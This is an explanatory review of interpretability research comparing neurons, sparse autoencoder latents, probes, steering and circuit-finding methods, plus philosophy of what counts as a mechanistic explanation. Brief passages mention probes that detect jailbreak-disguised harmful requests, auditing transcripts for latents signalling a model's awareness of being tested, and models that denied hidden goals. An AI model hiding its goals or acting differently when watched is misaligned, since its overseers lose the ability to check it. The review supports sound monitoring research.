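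Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how far down the range of activations one looks. At weaker activations, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. He argues that these weaker responses are nearly always related to the neuron's main meaning. Mowshowitz quotes his example of a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more words with "pr".

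That example supports his view that researchers give up too soon. But the harder we look for a connection, the more likely we are to find one by accident. Nearly any two things have something in common, and a label as broad as "voyages, ships and the technology of the period" can cover quite a lot. The audit would be more convincing if it included fake neurons, made by combining the examples of two real ones, to show how often the auditors find a single job where there isn't one.

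### What clean neurons would leave unsolved

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries neurons can do things together that can't be seen by examining any one of them. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

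Others were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to MIT Technology Review coverage summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

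Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because someone could name the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how the neurons together produce an answer.

A more basic reason to study combinations of neurons is that some features may have no neuron of their own, even if each neuron has one meaning. Arabic script in the one-layer transformer is an example. Similarly, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the model that Cammarata re-examined and found curve detectors that were missing from the well-studied family of curve neurons. It also found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. Someone who studied each neuron only in isolation would miss such features.

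Clean neurons wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream either, because neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions and their output directions must overlap. Most dictionaries describe the stream, which has no neurons. A researcher could avoid the stream by following connections from neuron to neuron, but would still have to deal with interference and with the attention heads that move information between tokens.

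How well neurons work in circuits is also in dispute. Marks and colleagues found that agreement circuits in Gemma 2 2B needed about a hundred times as many nodes when built from neurons as when built from dictionary features. But Arora and colleagues, in work connected with the research group Transluce, got an interpretable account of the Dallas example from plain neurons. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the second result depends on grouping neurons, so a person interprets sets of neurons rather than single ones.

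### Splitting the weights or changing the model

Neurons and latents are both ways of describing activations, while parameter decomposition splits up the model's weights. In January 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued for looking beyond activations in a post titled "Activation space interpretability may be doomed". Bushnaq posted later that month about attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for simple components that add up to the model's weights, such that only a few of them are needed for any one input.

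A two-by-two weight matrix shows the idea:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the first component outputs (4, 4), just as the full matrix does, and the second outputs (0, 0). On the input (1, −1), the second component outputs (2, −2), again the same as the full matrix, and the first outputs nothing. If the network only ever receives inputs along these two directions, each component is a separate mechanism. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would also add up to the right total, but both columns would be needed for every input.

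This approach is appealing because each component is part of the computation the model performs with a property, whereas a latent indicates only that the property is present. But many sets of components add up to the same weights, so the method still needs an objective that selects for few, simple components. Its results could therefore depend on the seed or the objective, as a dictionary's do, and researchers would have to run the same checks.

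Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyze. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and a circuit of neurons can be small enough to understand. Such a model can show what a language model's mechanisms might look like when they don't have to share weights. But it's a separate model, so we can't infer the units of an existing dense model from its clean units. The repaired InceptionV1 has the same limitation.

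### Results that would settle the dispute

The most useful test of Cammarata's claim would be a blind comparison on one language model. Raters would see examples from neurons, latents and fake units, each made by combining the examples of two neurons. The examples would cover the full range of activation strengths. Raters would write one label per unit, and a scorer would use the labels to predict activity on new text. If the fake units got a single convincing label nearly as often as real neurons, the 90% figure would mean little. If they rarely did, and the neurons' labels predicted their weak activations about as well as the latents' labels did, the main reason for preferring latents to neurons would no longer hold.

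Readable units can still be the wrong ones, so a second experiment should test what they explain. Researchers could build one circuit from neurons and another from latents that recur in nearly every seed, with the same number of nodes and no error nodes. They would then use each circuit to predict the effects of changing the model's activations on new prompts. It would be strong evidence for dictionaries if their circuits predicted these effects well and neuron circuits of the same size did not. If neuron circuits did as well, it would be hard to justify training a dictionary just to find the units, although latents might still be useful in practice. Researchers could test components of the weights in the same way.

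Dictionaries also need to recover the right features in cases where those features are known. The simplest such test is Chanin and colleagues' four-feature example, which ordinary dictionaries fail. If a design recovered both the general and the specific feature in every run, and also did so in larger networks built to carry out a known program, it would answer the best evidence that latents are products of the training objective. If it also worked without the number of features being set in advance, it would answer Leask and colleagues' objection about dictionary size.

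A model might not have one best set of units. Neurons might be best inside MLPs, subspaces for things like days of the week, and stable latents for much of the residual stream. Several circuits for the same behaviour can also pass the usual tests, so two sets of units might predict every intervention equally well. In that case, "the model's own units" would have no single meaning, and researchers would have to choose between descriptions on other grounds.

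## Tests of the methods against each other

One set of units may be more useful than another even if both describe a model equally well. A dictionary that has captured a model's features should help with practical tasks, such as detecting a harmful request or changing what the model writes about. A fair test compares the dictionary with a baseline, the simplest method that could do the same task. Few studies of dictionaries before 2025 included a strong baseline.

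### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of latents with ordinary probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. For each text, they saved Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. The ordinary probes took the whole activation as input, while the SAE probes took only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

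It was reasonable to expect the latents to help, because a probe on thousands of raw dimensions can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set or errors in a badly labelled one. If a few latents match the concept, a probe restricted to those latents is less likely to overfit.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on separate validation data, so that the test results don't influence the choice. Without SAEs, the practitioner had five methods to choose from, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers then added SAE probes to these options and checked whether test performance improved.

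With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions didn't change the picture:

- **Scarce data:** with anything from 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no average gain.
- **Class imbalance:** there was no average gain when positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
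- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, since the validation labels were now unreliable too. The SAE probe again had no average advantage.
- **Distribution shift:** on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, logistic regression generally did better.

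One latent shows how the last of these failures can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", wrongly suggests that it detects the concept rather than the English phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. That study had taken each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text instead of reading only the last token. When they did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. A fairer competitor also reads the whole text, and learns which tokens to weight:

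score = a1(x1·v) + a2(x2·v) + a3(x3·v) + …

where x1, x2 and so on are the activations at successive tokens, v is the probe's direction, and the weights a1, a2 and so on are a softmax of the dot products of the activations with a second learned vector. Adding this probe cut the SAE win rate to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that this happened to them repeatedly. A promising result for SAEs would disappear once they had found a strong baseline.

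In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed test on a single concept. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

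A linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. Probes on a few dozen latents fitted the training set almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

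Part of the problem was that the dictionary lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. Another possibility is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly with a few latents. They could not tell how much each explanation contributed. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this and other negative results.

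Both studies used labelled examples to choose latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested choosing a latent by its label alone. It took its concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the other methods. The table gives averages over the four layers, and the steering scores are explained below.

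| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
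| LoRA (a cheap form of finetuning) | not tested | 0.615 |

Choosing the latent by its performance on the training examples instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a much better detector than the one chosen by label. But anyone with enough labelled examples to find that detector could train a probe instead. The test was also fairly easy, judging by the score for word counts. A language model wrote the test texts after being told to include the concept, and the words alone were usually enough to identify it.

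A dictionary may not even be necessary for a sparse, readable detector. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, read the raw dimensions of the residual stream and kept only whether each number is positive or negative. They described each of 175 concepts by 50 example words and looked for dimensions whose sign separates those words from the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a dimension is positive for 90% of the words for animals and 30% of all other words. Its score is

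(1 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.8

which is above their threshold of 0.75, so it joins the detector for animals. A new word's score is the share of the selected dimensions that have the expected sign.

Across four models, these detectors had average AUROCs above 0.995 on single words. This overstates their accuracy, since the words were out of context and apparently included those used to choose the dimensions. In running text, the averages were 0.82 to 0.96. When a word had two senses, the detector scored it higher in the matching sense in 69–83% of cases, so it detects more than spelling. The method needs no training, so it is a useful baseline that a dictionary should beat.

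### Steering a model's output

In AxBench's steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers push its activations towards a concept. A language model then grades each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three grades makes the overall score 0, as happens with a fluent essay that never mentions the concept or a page that just repeats the concept's name.

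Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, did much better than the other methods. It is hard to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Among methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1 came close to finetuning. It learns its direction partly by making the desired answers more likely.

The linear probe was one of the best detectors and the worst steering method in the table. The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activation, while something unrelated varies widely along (0, 1). The probe's best direction is then (1, 0), because the second coordinate is too noisy to help with detection. But adding (1, 0) to an activation leaves out half of what the concept normally adds. The difference of means would be (1, 1), which may be why it steers better than the probe despite being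 no better at detection.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They scored latents by their effects because a latent's label may not match the words it promotes. For each latent, they multiplied its direction by the unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens it should promote. They then amplified the latent while running the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens became.

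Latents that scored well on this test were mostly in later layers, and few of them also closely tracked the same words in the input. In Gemma 2, amplifying a latent that responds to "primary" eventually made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a latent with a high output score for "hair" made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

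On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, the results were as follows.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

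Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from selecting latents, but they measure it against the scores in the original paper. Their rerun without selection already scored higher than that paper, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the grading model is inconsistent. Selection improved on the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 came from the rerun.

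Selection also removes concepts from the evaluation. The 0.546 is an average over the latents that passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA include concepts whose latents would have failed. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that it has no suitable latent. The result still shows that a dictionary contains good steering directions, and that a test that takes little compute can find them without labelled data.

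In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used tags from Stack Exchange as labels instead. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 of its forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to tags by how well each latent's activity predicted the tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well at steering as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

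The concepts differed from AxBench's and were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher. But the gap between latents and prompting almost closed on the part of the grade that measures only whether the concept appears. The latents also worked nearly as well when Jørgensen and Hansen left out Arad and colleagues' test of effects. Latents that reliably track a topic can therefore often cause it to appear too, provided the label is right. AxBench's low scores for SAEs seem to result partly from poor labels, as Wu and colleagues themselves had suspected.

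### Finding variables and circuits

Steering a model towards baseball doesn't show that a researcher has found a step in its computation, which is harder to do. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for finding such steps. Half of the benchmark tests how well methods locate one variable of a proposed algorithm, measured by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

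For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose one question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the second option is right, while another question labels them W, X, Y and Z, and the fourth is right. If a researcher copies only the position from the W–Z question into the A–D question, the model should answer "D", but it will answer "Z" if the researcher has copied the letter by mistake. For addition, the variable is the carried digit. Copying it from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

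All the methods could use labelled examples. Distributed alignment search (DAS) used them to learn new directions, while the others used them only to choose which existing units (raw dimensions, principal components or SAE latents) to swap. The table gives average accuracy over layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice questions come from a set of easy school science questions.

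| Units | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried digit, Gemma 2 2B | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Raw dimensions | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

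SAE latents were never clearly better than raw dimensions, and for the answer's position they were clearly worse. Bad labels can't explain this, because the selection didn't use labels. The result counts against dictionaries, whose latents are supposed to be better units than raw dimensions.

DAS was the best method overall, but it did not win every test. In a search for the answer's letter in Gemma, raw dimensions reached 99% at their best layer, against 94% for DAS. No method found a convincing representation of the carried digit in Gemma. The model may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently does.

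The other half of the benchmark compares automated methods for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. Mueller and colleagues measured what share of the model's logit difference each circuit recovers, at sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and averaged the distance from full recovery. A perfect method scores 0. On the indirect-object task, random circuits scored about 0.7 in all four models, while the gradient-based method EAP-IG scored between 0.01 and 0.04. EAP-IG did worse on difficult science questions, where its two versions scored 0.22 and 0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B.

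Exact patching of every edge, which EAP-IG only approximates, was excellent on GPT-2 small (0.02) but poor on Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0.49). The main reason for the poor score may be that Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, so it can mispredict the effect of removing many at once.

These scores measure only how well a circuit reproduces the model's preference between two answers. To check whether the searches find the right edges, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to use a known circuit. The two versions of EAP-IG picked out its edges with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.81, well above the 0.44 for random scores but well short of the 1.0 for full recovery.

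Several teams have since improved on these results in an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Averaging edge scores from several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. In the search for variables, low-dimensional and nonlinear maps produced the gains. The gains from nonlinear maps call for caution, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted nonlinear map can align almost any algorithm with a network.

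### New combinations of familiar concepts

Probes did well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but they can fail when concepts that never occurred together in training occur together later. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

The three directions used earlier, 120 degrees apart in a plane, are enough to show the problem. A probe has to detect feature 1. In its training data, features 1 and 2 are active together, or features 2 and 3 are, but never features 1 and 3. With all strengths equal to 1, the average activation is (0.5, 0.87) when feature 1 is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. The difference-of-means direction is w = (1.5, 0.87), and b is 0. The dot products of w with the three directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the probe's score is

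1.5 × (strength of feature 1 − strength of feature 3)

This is right for every training case, whatever the strengths of the features. The probe has learned to treat feature 3 as evidence against feature 1, because the two never appeared together. When they do appear together, the probe fails if feature 3 is the stronger one. More training on the old combinations can't fix this, and no other straight boundary would work for all three combinations.

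A method that looks for the few features that best explain each activation can solve this example. Given the right directions, it finds the correct strengths of features 1 and 3 even though it has never seen them together. In general, it takes an activation y and a dictionary W and searches for the latent values h that minimise

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ(|h1| + |h2| + |h3| + …)

The search starts afresh for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its output in one step, using weights learned from the training data and the combinations common in that data.

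The difference could matter in models of realistic size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a search of this kind needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. By this calculation, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions is large enough for the search but not for the linear readout.

The tests used artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the correct directions were known. On new combinations of concepts, the search with the correct dictionary reached about 97% accuracy at every size. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations, and both did much worse than the search. An older dictionary learning method, which also searches separately for each activation, reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts,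 it was less accurate than the probe.

The SAEs' poor recovery came mostly from their dictionaries, whose directions were often wrong. When the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its fast encoder with the full search, recovery hardly improved. The older method also learned poor directions at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. More training data helped the older method in the smaller tests but did not solve the SAEs' problem.

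On this account, sparse features are defensible in general, but SAEs are a flawed way to find them. The evidence comes from data the researchers built to fit the superposition hypothesis. They also ran eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, where the older method averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. Those tasks contained no new combinations of concepts, because no public language benchmark separates them in this way. Nobody yet knows how often real probes fail for this reason.

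### Discovering an unknown concept

Supporters of dictionary learning can reply that nearly all these tests specify what to look for, either by supplying labelled examples of harmful requests or by naming the variable to find. An SAE's latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that is unavailable to a probe on the same activation, and the probe is also trained for the specific task. Dictionaries are meant to suggest what to investigate when an engineer doesn't know what is wrong with a model and so has no labels with which to train a probe.

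Smith and colleagues accept much of this. Despite their negative result, they expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious failures, and they named model auditing as a promising use. In their own project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. The training data included harmless questions, but all the harmful requests were instructions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They removed this clue and similar ones before the main comparison, so the SAEs had improved the data for that comparison, even though the linear probe performed better in it.

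Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But the researchers also found the flaw with a baseline method, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Its highest scores were mostly on punctuation.

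Their best case for SAEs concerns CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent, from a dictionary of about a million, was active on ungrammatical sentences. It was often active on sentences labeled grammatical too, and when the researchers read these, many were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, presumably because the dictionary was trained without the faulty labels. However, logistic regression had also flagged ungrammatical sentences that were labeled grammatical, so a careful researcher could have found the problem without an SAE.

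Dictionaries have an advantage over probes for finding flaws in a dataset because they give a list of separate candidates, whereas a probe's single direction mixes everything that helped it predict the label. If there are three flaws, three latents may reveal them individually. The labels and examples published on Neuronpedia also make the list quick to read.

Looking for problems in a dataset is a fairly narrow form of discovery, because the researcher already has two classes to compare. Reading a conversation without a hypothesis is harder. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain how researchers at Anthropic use SAEs for this. They look for important active latents in transcripts where a model behaves worryingly, some of which represent distress or the model's awareness that someone is testing it. They can then use these latents as probes on other transcripts. The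 number of activations makes this difficult. If 50 latents are active at each token, a 200-token turn produces 10,000 activations to interpret, many of them about grammar or particular words.

Der and colleagues therefore averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and trained an SAE on the averages. The same turn now has only 50 active latents. They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with a conversation in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active latent of the turn-averaged SAE represented wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

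On a larger set of turns, a language model chose the turn-averaged SAE's latents over the ordinary SAE's as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked out the right turn from a set of ten 95% of the time using the ordinary latents, which often reveal particular words from the text, compared with 74% using the turn-averaged ones.

These results show that one kind of SAE can summarise a conversation better than another, but not that SAEs beat a simpler method, such as asking a language model to read the conversation and list anything odd. That method would probably catch the wrong answer to the puzzle. SAEs would have a clearer advantage where the text doesn't reveal the problem, as with the models that denied their hidden goals.

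### The best method for each task

| Task | Best method in these comparisons |
|---|---|
| Detect a concept, given labelled examples | Linear probe or difference of means |
| Make a model write about a concept | Prompting, followed by finetuning |
| Locate a variable of a proposed algorithm | Distributed alignment search |
| Find the heads and MLPs behind a behaviour | EAP-IG, improved by combining several scores |
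| Detect concepts in new combinations | Sparse search, if the dictionary is right |
| Suggest properties that nobody thought to test | SAE latents, on limited evidence |

SAEs are the leading choice only for the last task, and in the dataset examples a simpler method could have found the same flaws. Their advantage there is mainly speed and convenience. This can help a lot when someone has thousands of transcripts to check, but it falls short of the original hope that a dictionary would provide better units for every purpose. Once someone has found a candidate concept with an SAE, the sensible next step is to collect labelled examples and train a probe for it.

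## What counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour

Prompting was the best way to make a model write about a chosen concept, but a prompt doesn't explain how the model does it. A method can therefore perform best in a practical comparison without explaining the model's behaviour. To judge probes, circuits and dictionaries as explanations, we need to know what an explanation should contain, and researchers disagree about that.

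### Four conditions and two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition, because there is no aether.
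- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

An explanation can be of the right kind and still be mistaken, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask how well it fits the model. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness requires the same steps, so the explanation's intermediate values should closely match the model's activations at each layer. On phrases like "The keys to the cabinets", where both nouns are plural, the rule "agree with the nearest noun" always gives the right verb. If the model tracks the subject instead, the rule is behaviourally faithful on those phrases but not explanatorily faithful.

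A good explanation also has to compress the model's computation into something a person can understand. A printout of every multiplication in the network is perfectly faithful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it even amounts to a formal proof that the model gives a certain output, but nobody would learn much from it. The right amount of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its safety would need far more precision. All this assumes that people can understand the concepts a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism and leave the arguments for and against it to future work.

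Explanatory faithfulness is hard to define because explanations and activations take different forms. An explanation might be "the subject is plural", but the activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so someone has to decide which activations count as "plural". Most of the dispute over whether a model has a single correct explanation is about how much freedom to allow in this choice.

### Four results about one sentence

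On James Woodward's account, a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, and a good one lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt this account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Mechanists such as William Bechtel and Carl Craver also want to know the parts of a system, what each part does and how the parts work together. Under Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, changing the part should change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour should change the part.

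The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a computation: its goal, the algorithm and representations that achieve the goal, and the physical implementation. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet", the goal is to produce a verb that agrees with "keys". Grammarians described this rule long ago, and researchers have complete access to the implementation. Probes, dictionaries and circuits are all attempts to describe the middle level.

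Suppose researchers have four results about this phrase. A probe reads whether the subject is singular or plural from the activation at "cabinet". A dictionary has a latent labelled "plural noun" that is active at "keys". Patching a few attention heads from "The key to the cabinet" changes the model's next word from "are" to "is". An attribution graph connects the plural-noun latent to another latent, at "cabinet", that promotes plural verbs. All four results are model-level, but they differ on the other conditions.

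| Result | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for number | The information is there, but the model may not use that direction | No | Yes, by accuracy on new phrases |
| Plural-noun latent | Disputed, because another dictionary may lack it | No, though steering can add one causal link | Yes, if the label has to predict activity on new text |
| Patched heads | Yes, heads are parts of the architecture | Partly: it locates a cause without saying what the heads do | Yes, by patching on new phrases |
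| Graph of latents | Disputed, for the same reason as the latent | Mostly, with gaps at error nodes and attention | Yes, by interventions on the original model |

On Woodward's account, the probe doesn't explain why the model writes "are", because it shows which activations go with plural subjects but not what would happen if an activation changed. It does meet half of Craver's test, since changing the subject changes the activation. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the verb changes would test the other half.

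Geiger and colleagues use similar criteria for when part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. For example, if patching an activation makes the model treat a singular subject as plural and write "are", the patched activation misrepresents the subject.

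The plural-noun latent explains no more than the probe does, because the latent's label describes a state of the model but not how that state arises or what it causes.

The patched heads explain something in Woodward's sense, because the model would have written "is" if they had carried information from a singular subject. A mechanist would still want to know what each head does. Wang and colleagues answered this for the indirect-object circuit by studying where the heads attend and what they output. Without that work, a list of heads would only show where the computation happens.

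The graph comes closest to what a mechanist wants, because it has labelled parts and measured connections. It can also be used to answer several what-if questions at once, though only for one prompt. However, it does not explain attention, so it misses the step that makes this sentence hard, the choice of "keys" over the nearer noun. An analysis of the attention head's query and key vectors would explain that step better, although its parts are harder to label.

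### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Some researchers would call all four results mechanistic, and others would use the word only for the last two. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word. The narrow technical use requires a causal claim, and the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural use refers to a particular research movement, and the broad cultural use to the whole field of interpretability.

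Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to a divide between natural language processing researchers, who had their own tradition of interpretability, and a separate community that called its work "mechanistic interpretability". In the cultural sense of the word, whether a probe is mechanistic depends partly on who trained it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions are a stricter version of the narrow technical sense. They say that work outside their definition can be just as valuable, so a probe that doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability may still be worth using.

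### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if everyone accepted the four conditions, several explanations of the same behaviour might meet them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

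Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find circuits and then interpret them. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the labels correctly predicted one another from layer to layer. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

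The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. In a test of just two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of assigning an algorithm's variables to neurons gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

A network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Its inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and its neurons are

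h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), h3 = ReLU(a − b), h4 = ReLU(b − a)

Its output is ½h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, and anything above 0.4 counts as "true".

| a, b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output | From h1 and h2 only | From h3 and h4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

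Either pair of neurons is a perfect circuit. The first pair computes "at least one, but not both", and the second computes "a without b, or b without a". The labels are ambiguous too. Neuron h1 is an OR gate if values from 1 upwards count as "true", but an AND gate if only 2 counts. Both labels are consistent with the full network's output, because the other three neurons already determine it.

Stricter criteria would remove some of this ambiguity. This network runs both algorithms and adds the results, so either pair alone would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test. h1 is ambiguous only if we insist on a true-or-false label, because an explanation could instead describe it as counting the true inputs. Restricting labels to logic gates probably also accounts for some of the 45,543 labellings. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss this way because they had already passed a causal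 test.

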